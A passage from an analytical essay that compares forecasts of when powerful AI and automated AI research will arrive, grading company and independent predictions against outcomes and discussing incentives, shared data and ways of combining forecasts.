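Some people thought developers had not yet learned to scale up reinforcement learning, and that progress would jump when they did. In August 2025 Greenblatt pointed out that large increases in such training had not yet produced any very large jumps. That point is less convincing now, because Mowshowitz thinks the results of public models could support a sudden improvement with Claude Mythos. But it isn't public how much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning.

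Two replies have held up well. Greenblatt thought superexponential growth would have to take effect within about two doublings for Anthropic's forecast to be right, and the trend has not steepened that sharply. He also thought that trend-breaking breakthroughs come about once a decade, which implies about an 11% chance of one in the 14 months to January 2027. The known acceleration doesn't seem to have required such a breakthrough.

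His case for a delay after coding also largely holds. METR compares AI with good engineers, not the best ones, and AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them.

Greenblatt's own substitution shows how much this delay matters. He supposed that AI would meet Anthropic's June 2026 checkpoint, with engineers working about three times as fast. On that assumption, his median for full automation of AI research would have moved to around mid-2029, and his median for powerful AI to the start of 2031, nearly four years after Anthropic's date. Most of their disagreement would have remained even if he had accepted Anthropic's view of how fast coding would improve up to June.

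### What would settle the disagreement

The table lists the assumptions that matter most and the measurements that could test them. Some measurements would need data that only AI companies have. To measure the share of tasks AI can do, Epoch AI has started with a list of more than sixty kinds of AI research work, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

| Assumption | Value that supports later dates | Value that supports the companies' dates | Deciding measurement |
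|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the time-horizon trend | Each doubling takes as long as the last, or longer | Each doubling is at least 10% quicker | Horizons on new, much longer tasks over at least four doublings |
| Present uplift inside AI companies | 2 to 4 | 10 or more | Controlled trials, or transcripts of real work with independent estimates of human time |
| Exponent from engineering speed to AI progress | About 0.23 | About 0.54 for Anthropic's date, if engineers work 5 times as fast | Uplift and rate of progress in the same company over the same months |
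| Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | 17-fold or more | About 4.5-fold | Repeated ratings of the same research tasks as models improve |
| Research taste | AI gets a small part of the gain from a new human method | AI regularly matches new human methods | Repeats of Epoch AI's test with papers the models have not seen |
| Computing power for experiments | More labour soon stops helping | AI gets much more from each experiment | Progress by teams with equal AI access but different computing budgets |
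| Difficulty of finding improvements | Each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice the effort of the last | Each takes less than twice the effort | Research effort per doubling for current language models |
| Data from outside AI research | New fields need slow real-world projects | AI learns new fields from little data | Time and data a model needs to match experts in an unfamiliar field |

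## Checking both kinds of forecast against what happened

Collecting the measurements that would settle these assumptions will take months or years. But the dates in several older forecasts from AI companies and independent forecasters have already passed, and comparing those forecasts with what happened gives some idea of which group tends to be early and which tends to be late.

### Scoring a forecast

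The usual score for a forecast with a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. For example, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open maths problem by December 2027. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis that month with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that carries a $1 million prize. Todd's score is (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86. If no AI had solved such a problem by the deadline,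 he would have scored about 0.005.

A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so a single miss is very little evidence about the forecaster. Someone who correctly judges the odds of ten unrelated events to be 50% should expect five misses, and will have seven or more about 17% of the time through bad luck. Related forecasts provide even less evidence. If all ten depend on AI progress continuing at the same speed, one slowdown could make them all wrong.

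Company forecasts rarely include a probability, so a reader who wants to calculate a Brier score has to infer the probability. Comparing the predicted wait with the actual wait is often easier. If somebody predicted a capability within six months and it took a year, the forecast was off by a factor of two.

Marking forecasts only as right or wrong hides how late they were. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online list of prominent predictions, had settled 5 of its 12 forecasts by August 2026. It counted only one as correct, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of the four misses was Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, although he wrote only that they "may". The list also deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so its one-in-five success rate probably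 understates how often company forecasts come true.

### Company forecasts that have come due

In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic would presumably have said "more than 90%" if it could, so even inside Amodei's own company, reaching 90% took at least 15 months, two and a half times the longest wait he predicted. His more tentative forecast, that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026, also failed.

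These forecasts were wrong, but not wildly so. Someone who assumed in March 2025 that AI would still be writing a small share of Anthropic's code in mid-2026 would have been further off than Amodei.

OpenAI's goal of an AI research intern by September 2026 had a better result. When OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal, it defined an intern as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them a few days long, and gave several kinds of evidence:

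- By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Before June the figure had been below 1.
- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. At the start of the year the median researcher had made only modest use of agents.
- The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot.
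- Between January and July, agents generally succeeded more often on tasks of several levels of difficulty.

Most of this evidence is about how much work the agents do, not how good it is. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 figure as days of "research output", but it measures running time. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful still raises it. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these numbers.

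The success rates are more relevant, but they also have problems. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If many of those were failures, the published rates are too high. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the definition, which allows for human direction, but tasks lasting a few days presumably need even more help. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

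Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published its own assessment, and that no outsider can check the work. The objection is fair, but OpenAI didn't choose every part of the definition after seeing the results. In March, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) had already described the intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. The definition also requires that tasks be well defined and that people direct the work. These requirements are more convenient for OpenAI, and neither appears in the October 2025 wording.

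It seems reasonable to record the goal as met, with a note that OpenAI graded itself. Gear Live suggests checking whether OpenAI releases better models faster than it used to, which outsiders could do.

Other industry forecasts have done much worse. AI Forecast Ledger also lists as a miss Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Musk has repeatedly postponed his dates for self-driving cars too. In 2016 he aimed to have a Tesla drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first paid robotaxi service began in June 2025, as a small operation in Austin with employees monitoring from inside the cars.

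According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Schmidt's forecast shows that a bold industry forecast can beat the expert consensus by decades, though one good forecast doesn't make him a reliable forecaster, since somebody was likely to be right by chance.

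Todd concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule only if AI's share of code reached 90% by September 2026, three months after Anthropic put it at more than 80%. Todd worked out the rule for short forecasts after the events, and nobody has yet tested it on forecasts two or three years ahead.

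### The status of Anthropic's forecast

As of December 2026, the deadline in Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by "late 2026 or early 2027" has not passed, and on a charitable reading it does not pass until July 2027. The table compares current AI with the four properties in Anthropic's 2025 description and the two that appear only in Amodei's 2024 essay.

| Criterion | Evidence | Met by December 2026? |
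|---|---|---|
| Matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Major results in mathematics, weaker judgement elsewhere | Only in some fields |
| Can use every interface that people use for digital work | 72.6% on a test of simple computer tasks in 2025 | Mostly |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Half of checkable 27-hour tasks, but frequent help on real research | Partly |
| Controls laboratory equipment, robots and machines | Growing use in warehouses, factories and laboratories | Partly |
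| Can run in millions of copies (2024 only) | No public figure for the best models | Unknown |
| Works at 10 to 100 times human speed (2024 only) | Several times human speed on METR's tasks | Probably not |

The case for the first criterion is strongest in mathematics, where AI now does work that would make a human mathematician famous. The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In September, OpenAI's AI also seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which also carries a $1 million prize. Todd notes, however, that formally validating the result could take several years.

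Mathematics is also where one would expect AI to reach this level first. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful. The proofs are therefore weak evidence about AI's abilities in biology or engineering, where a good idea may take months to test.

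The evidence on long tasks depends heavily on where the tasks come from. Naam compares a 26.7-hour horizon at 80% reliability, extrapolated from benchmark scores for September, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. It is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Critics of the comparison suggest that some of the real tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but outsiders can't test the second suggestion because Anthropic hasn't published similar data.

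METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully. That is less than the tenfold minimum in Amodei's essay, but companies can make agents faster by using more computing power.

Greenblatt's checkpoints are a second way to check whether the forecast is on schedule. The speedups that Anthropic's staff reported in April and November would put the company ahead of schedule, but the speedup METR measured in February was well short of the March checkpoint. The December checkpoint is easier to judge because it requires AI to do virtually all research engineering without people, and no AI company has announced that its AI can do this.

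The forecast could still come true. Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% for the whole period before 2028, so the probability they would give for the first half of 2027 must be lower, but it is likely well above Redwood Research's 6%.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* makes many dated numerical predictions, so its authors can check it before its main prediction comes due. They estimate how fast events are moving as a percentage of the scenario's pace. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put this at about 65%, and by July they had revised it to 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. The scenario was then 16 months old, so that range put the world about one and a half to five months behind it.

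| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| An AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

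The last row comes from Todd, and the others from Lifland and Kokotajlo. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted, even though most of the technical measures lagged.

The measured pace of progress depends a good deal on the averaging method. In the February grading, averages over categories put progress at 58–66% of the forecast pace, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result also depends on the version of the forecast. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasting group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

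The scenario's predictions about China have been less accurate. It predicted that the Chinese government would be consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the authors concede that this doesn't seem to have happened. They were roughly right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind the American ones. A combined benchmark score put the gap at about four months, though the authors suspect it is larger.

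Lifland and Kokotajlo are also grading their own work, as OpenAI did, but they published their predictions in advance and put every result in a spreadsheet, so anyone can dispute a grade. Naam objects to the measure itself. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the scenario's time horizons are more than 110 times those measured inside OpenAI and Google. Both assessments can be right, because the scenario has been fairly accurate about METR's tests but would have badly misled a reader who took those tests to represent ordinary research work.

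Since November, one measure has been ahead of *AI 2027*. According to Lifland and colleagues, the 1.7-fold speedup from AI implied by METR's study of Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the speedup from AI had been one of the measures furthest behind. AI may have become much more useful to researchers over the summer, or one of the two estimates may be wrong.

### How the authors' medians moved

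Kokotajlo moved his medians later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute part of the change in April to faster measured progress. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Both forecasters moved their dates earlier again in November because of METR's study of Anthropic.

Forecast dates that move both earlier and later are a good sign. If a forecaster's dates always moved the same way, the next change would be predictable, and the forecaster should already have made it.

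The size of the changes is more worrying. In December 2025 Lifland gave the automated coder only a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027. Less than a year later he thought a more capable system was likely to arrive in 2027. Even the group's fastest forecast had given METR's central estimate a probability below 4%. Several such unlikely events within a year would suggest that the distributions were too narrow, though any one of them could happen by chance. The new medians are also forecasts, and events in 2027 may show that the old ones were right.

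### Time horizons and other independent forecasts

In late 2025 Greenblatt extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. The longest horizon in the November report by Kinniment and colleagues is 27 hours, which is about 70% higher and came six weeks before the end of his forecast period. At the current doubling time, a 70% difference equals two to three months of progress.

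The two numbers come from different sets of tasks, however, and changing the tasks can change a model's score. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. If the November change raised scores as much as the January change raised GPT-5's, the 27 hours would be about 17 on the earlier tasks, close to what Greenblatt expected. The November change may instead have lowered scores. Naam tried to continue the earlier scale and got 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, so the horizon at 50% would be longer still.

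The scores also depend on how long the tasks take humans, and errors in those times add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is much more reliable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

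Greenblatt's forecast for 80% reliability allows a better test. He extrapolated to 3 hours by the end of 2026, but Todd says AI reached that in April, eight months early. That gap is nearly two doublings at the rate Greenblatt had measured in 2025, which is too much for the January revision to explain, so his extrapolation was probably too slow.

Greenblatt had revised his forecast in the opposite direction shortly before. In August 2025 he noted that arguments for very fast progress might have implied an 8-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The 8-hour horizon therefore arrived roughly six months later than those arguments suggested, but sooner than the slower trend he fell back on predicted.

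In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year (her median), with a range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. The November figure is close to her January median, but the change of tasks makes it hard to tell whether that forecast was right.

Larger groups of forecasters did well on 2025 and badly on 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for simple computer tasks (60% against a result of 72.6%) and for Cybench, a hacking test (by 20 points). They were too high for fixing software bugs (88% against 81%), as Lifland and Kokotajlo point out. Forecasters also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies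 by about half.

Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of his panel. AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.

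Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low mainly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a tournament on longer-term risks, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that simply extended trends, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities. This offers some support for extending a trend, but it doesn't solve Todd's problem, because somebody still has to choose which trend to extend.

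Forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Most of the growth models also predict little change this early.

### Which way each side errs

On this record, company leaders tend to forecast too early and independent forecasters too late, at least about what AI can do. In her 2020 model, Cotra also underestimated progress by assuming that algorithms would improve far more slowly than they did. The main exception is *AI 2027*, an independent forecast in which most of the technical predictions were too early.

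There is little evidence. Between October 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and their leaders made at least 15 dated statements about future AI, and only three have clear results. Two are forecasts Amodei made at the same time about the share of code that AI would write. The third is OpenAI's statement about its research intern, and OpenAI itself wrote the final definition and graded the result.

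Independent forecasters have many more resolved predictions, but most are about benchmarks and revenue over the same two years. Progress was fast in that period, so optimists looked good on nearly every question. If progress had been slow, the ranking could have reversed without any forecaster changing methods.

No forecast of powerful AI or transformative AI has yet come due with a clear result. Anthropic's will probably be the first, in mid-2027.

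## Judging incentives, private information and shared data

The record is too short to show who forecasts better, so judging the forecasts also depends on what each forecaster knows and what they gain from predicting a given date. AI companies know things about their own systems that outsiders don't, but they benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Modellers usually have less money at stake, though some of their data comes from the same companies.

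### What companies know first

A company can use its new models before anybody else. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly because, Scientific American reports, it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities. In most cases this head start probably lasts months rather than years, because companies need revenue from their models to pay for the next ones. But with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a company six months ahead of its public releases would have a model that can do tasks about three times as long as its public models can.

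Companies can keep data on staff productivity private for longer, since nothing forces them to publish it. Anthropic released some in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, but companies can choose which figures to release and when.

Companies also know how much computing power they will have. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that reserving and building data centres takes a year or two. Outsiders have only rough totals. The Decoder puts Anthropic's reported plans at 10 gigawatts or more over the next few years and OpenAI's 2025 partnerships at over 30 gigawatts, but many details of OpenAI's deals are unclear.

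Inside knowledge of present coding uplift removes a smaller share of forecast error when the milestone is further away. Suppose uplift is either 2 or 4 and only insiders know which, while nobody knows whether (uplift − 1) will double every 5 months or every 3.6. With 5-month doublings, an outsider who guesses the wrong uplift gets a date about 8 months off, however distant the milestone. A wrong doubling time adds an error of 1.4 months per doubling, or about 3 months for a milestone one year away and 17 months for one five years away. If the two errors are added together, inside knowledge removes about 70% of the total error at one year but only a third at five.

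Insiders can also misjudge their own company. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it had underestimated its need for computing power. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards.

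### Reasons to name an early or a late date

Forecasting that transformative AI will arrive soon can help a company raise money, hire ambitious researchers, get press coverage and persuade governments to grant its requests. But it can also bring regulation and public alarm, and make it harder for the company to claim it didn't foresee the danger if its product causes harm. The potential liability is large. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells investors even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

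These opposing incentives may explain why people read the S-1 so differently. Mills and Nolan describe its risk warnings as perhaps the wildest in the history of share offerings, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because Mills and Nolan compare the warnings with those of other companies, and Mowshowitz compares them with how serious he thinks the danger is.

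Anthropic's forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027" would be an odd choice for pure hype, because a date that specific will embarrass the company if it turns out to be wrong, while "soon" would not. But a sincere forecast can still be biased. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join an AI company, where many of their colleagues agree with them. People can also remember a forecast as firmer than it was. On the podcast, Amodei recalled having said that powerful AI would arrive "in 2026, maybe 2027", but in his 2024 essay he had written only that it could come as early as 2026.

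### What costly actions show

A company that believes its own date should be willing to risk money on it. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if a country of geniuses, worth trillions of dollars, was a year or two away. Amodei replied that revenue might reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing tenfold a year. But he said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought computing power on that assumption and growth was only fivefold, or powerful AI came a year late. Patel thought the same caution would make sense for someone who expected AI to take ten years to generate trillions.

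Caution is only weak evidence that Amodei privately expects a later date. Suppose a huge order would raise the company's value by half if powerful AI arrived on time and bankrupt it otherwise. The order pays off on average only if the chance of on-time arrival is above two-thirds (1 ÷ 1.5), so a company that put the chance at 60% would sensibly refuse.

Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. Mills reports that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, although customers can cut their usage fairly quickly.

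Anthropic must therefore expect demand to grow a lot, but that growth needn't involve powerful AI. Spread evenly over five years, the payments would be $160 billion a year, about 2.4 times current revenue. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that annualised revenue had been $4 billion in July 2025 and that Anthropic expected it to pass $50 billion by about mid-2026. Revenue could grow much more slowly than that and still cover the payments.

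Amodei argued that spending across the industry matches his timeline. He estimated that companies would build 10–15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that the amount would roughly triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. But the figures for later years extend a trend and aren't backed by signed contracts, so nobody has yet put money at risk on them.

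The companies' revenue projections were much less dramatic than their public timelines. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic projected combined revenue of $85 billion for 2027, or about 0.3% of the US economy, in a year when AI was supposed to be able to do most white-collar work. Amodei attributes the gap to revenue lagging behind capability, probably by one or two years and conceivably by five, though he found it hard to imagine that AI revenue wouldn't reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

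The projections were too low, since the two companies passed $100 billion a year in July 2026. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that AI companies hype their forecasts, because a company exaggerating to raise money would presumably exaggerate the numbers investors care about most. But companies may also choose figures that investors will believe. OpenAI had projected $100 billion for 2028, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no example of a company growing from about $10 billion to $100 billion so quickly. Investors might have found a higher projection harder to believe, even if OpenAI privately expected more.

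Profits give another hint about private expectations. Amodei said that AI developers make a profit when they underestimate demand, because they must buy computing power in advance. Anthropic had told investors to expect profits from 2028, according to Patel, but by June 2026 it was on course for its first profitable quarter. By Amodei's reasoning, Anthropic's private plans had underestimated demand, but demand can exceed expectations without AI becoming more capable than expected.

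Statements in an S-1 are more credible than remarks in an interview because investors can sue if the filing is misleading. The risk of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every conceivable risk, so including one doesn't mean the company thinks it likely. Anthropic's risk section is almost 70,000 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's.

The business plan is better evidence of what Anthropic expects. According to Mowshowitz, the plan centers on "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors, and Anthropic maintains that it will lose to its rivals without this. That suggests Anthropic is betting seriously on automated AI research, but it doesn't give a date, and in *When AI builds itself* Anthropic put "20XX?" beside the same stage.

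Calls to slow down are hard to interpret. In June, Anthropic asked for an option to pause AI development, days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", and Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down. A company risks little by asking everybody to slow down if its rivals are unlikely to agree. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as ruling out slowing down alone.

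Altman and Musk backed Amodei's later call in September. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was putting safety first and would not sell shares to the public that year. Delaying a share sale can be costly, but companies also do it for financial reasons. Someone can also sincerely call for a slowdown without thinking powerful AI is likely to arrive soon, since a 10% chance of losing control of AI within two years would be reason enough.

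Anthropic sometimes accepts losses on principle. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal makes it less plausible that everything the company does is marketing, but it isn't evidence of when powerful AI will arrive.

### Goals, definitions and self-fulfilling forecasts

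A company can help its own forecast come true. Once OpenAI has set March 2028 as its goal for an automated AI researcher, its managers can move staff and computing power to the project, and investors who believe in the goal may fund more of both.

Money alone doesn't bring the arrival date forward much. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as in Kwa's model, a company that doubles its computing power reaches any given level of effective compute only about three months sooner (ln 2 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.27 years). The effect is somewhat larger if the extra computing power also speeds up the search for better algorithms. A forecast of early arrival can also prevent itself from coming true by alarming governments into stopping development.

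The choice of definition can make a bigger difference. OpenAI graded its own research intern against a definition it published with the result, and companies have similar freedom in defining "recursive self-improvement". *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of it in current systems. Many observers replied that coding agents working for human engineers are a long way from AI that manages the whole process. A company that counts these agents as recursive self-improvement can announce progress immediately. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, expects recursive self-improvement to take longer than Anthropic expects.

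### Modellers' own biases

Modellers also benefit from attention, and a forecast of transformative AI in 2027 attracts more attention than a forecast for 2050. Some have ties to the companies. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to study the company's research from the inside. Matthew Barnett, who helped devise the Direct Approach, co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Such ties don't determine a forecaster's views, though. Barnett, for example, has warned that shortages of data and computing power are obstacles to recursive self-improvement.

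A bigger problem is how many choices modellers have, with 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland share the model and most of their evidence, so much of the difference between their medians for top-expert-dominating AI must come from their own judgement. In August 2026 a reader pointed out that these medians had not moved closer together, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

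The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift values. He also raised his parameter for how fast AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 because of an unpublished evaluation, so modellers have private information too.

The forecasters also have some freedom when they grade themselves. In August they removed some older predictions from their assessment of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had also wrongly predicted how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and one of them later suggested that they should perhaps have left that prediction out, since public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. The suggestion is sensible, but nobody would have had reason to make it if the prediction had come true, and following it would have raised the estimated pace of progress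 and moved their forecasts earlier.

Modellers who agree to extend a trend may still choose different trends. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. A forecaster who extends that trend and expects AGI when a leading company has annual revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion would forecast its arrival between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

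An Epoch AI essay that argues for timelines of several decades also considers a revenue trend that, if extended, suggests AI could do all remote work within about ten years. The essay puts the chance of that at only around 30%, partly on the grounds that AI will become slower and more expensive on longer and more varied tasks.

A single quarter's data can also change the result. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 4.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $10 trillion a year around the end of 2029, a year later than the trend of tenfold annual growth implies.

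### Shared data

Company forecasts and models can be wrong together because they rely on some of the same evidence. The table shows where AI Futures Project gets the data for its three ways of forecasting the automated coder. It also includes a fourth check, which takes the date from *AI 2027* and adjusts it for the pace of events so far.

| Method | Main evidence | An error that could distort it |
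|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | Anthropic staff surveys, METR's study and private estimates | Staff exaggerate more over time |
| Revenue | Revenue of the leading developer, recently Anthropic | Sales grow for reasons unrelated to ability |
| Time horizon | METR's tests of the companies' models | The tests are much easier than real work |
| Pace of *AI 2027* | Uplift, revenue, time horizons and other measures | The forecasters choose which predictions to count |

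Kokotajlo thought the agreement among the first three methods made the forecast somewhat more trustworthy, and he saw further agreement in the fourth. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. But the estimate of the pace already includes uplift, revenue and time horizons, so it mostly repeats the same evidence.

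The agreement among the three methods has some value. Overly tidy METR tasks wouldn't change the answers to a staff survey, and Anthropic's revenue wouldn't rise if its staff overestimated how much AI helps them. A serious error in just one method would probably have given it a different date from the other two.

The three methods agree, but they could all be wrong for the same reason. If Anthropic found a one-off improvement that made its models much better, staff would report more uplift, customers would spend more and METR would measure longer time horizons. That single jump could then look like faster growth in all three methods. The forecasters corrected the uplift trend for one such jump, the arrival of Mythos, but they may not recognise the next one.

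The revenue method can also agree with the others too easily, because its result depends heavily on a guess. In the earlier example of $50 billion growing sixfold a year, a guess of $1 trillion gave a wait of 20 months. Guessing $100 billion would give 5 months, and guessing $10 trillion would give about three years. Someone who already expects the automated coder in 2028 may find $1 trillion the most natural guess without doing any arithmetic. The agreement made Kokotajlo only slightly more confident, which seems about right.

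Company forecasts also draw on public evidence. Clark based his 60% forecast mainly on public information, and he told Axios that he was looking at "a technological trend" that would, if anything, get faster. If public tests overstate how well AI does real research, his date and AI Futures Project's could both be too early.

METR's study of Anthropic linked the models more closely to the companies' forecasts. If AI Futures Project's dates are now closer to Anthropic's, that is partly because they rely on Anthropic's data. The growth models depend much less on AI companies. Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed of automation from the history of American industry, so their slower forecast of economic growth is more independent.

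## Weighting and combining the forecasts

Anyone who wants to act on several forecasts of the same milestone by the same date must first combine them into one probability. Epoch AI published an early attempt in 2023, for which eight staff members rated ten forecasts of transformative AI or AGI. They estimated how likely the assumptions and method of each of five models were to be essentially accurate, and how likely the forecasters behind five judgement-based forecasts were to be well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Epoch AI then averaged the ratings within each group, so that each group's weights add up to about 1.

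| Forecast | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight | Chance of arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% |
| Count of major AI discoveries | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% |
| Simulation of a whole human brain | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% |
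| **Judgement** | | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 | 63% |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky's personal forecast | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 | 44% |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 | 40% |

The combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgement forecasts. Epoch AI kept the two groups apart because it saw models as a starting point and judgement forecasts as what people believe after considering everything, models included. Merging the groups would count some evidence twice. For example, Cotra based her personal forecast on her model, and the staff member who gave the model the highest weight did the same for her forecast.

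The combined forecast depends heavily on whose weights one uses. With the average weights, the models' figures in the last column combine to 29% by 2050. (Epoch AI fitted a curve to each forecast first and got 27%.) The weights of the staff member who trusted Cotra's model most give 41%, and the weights of the one who trusted it least give 16%. The forecasts date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are of little use now, but the method still works with newer forecasts.

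### Linear and logarithmic pools

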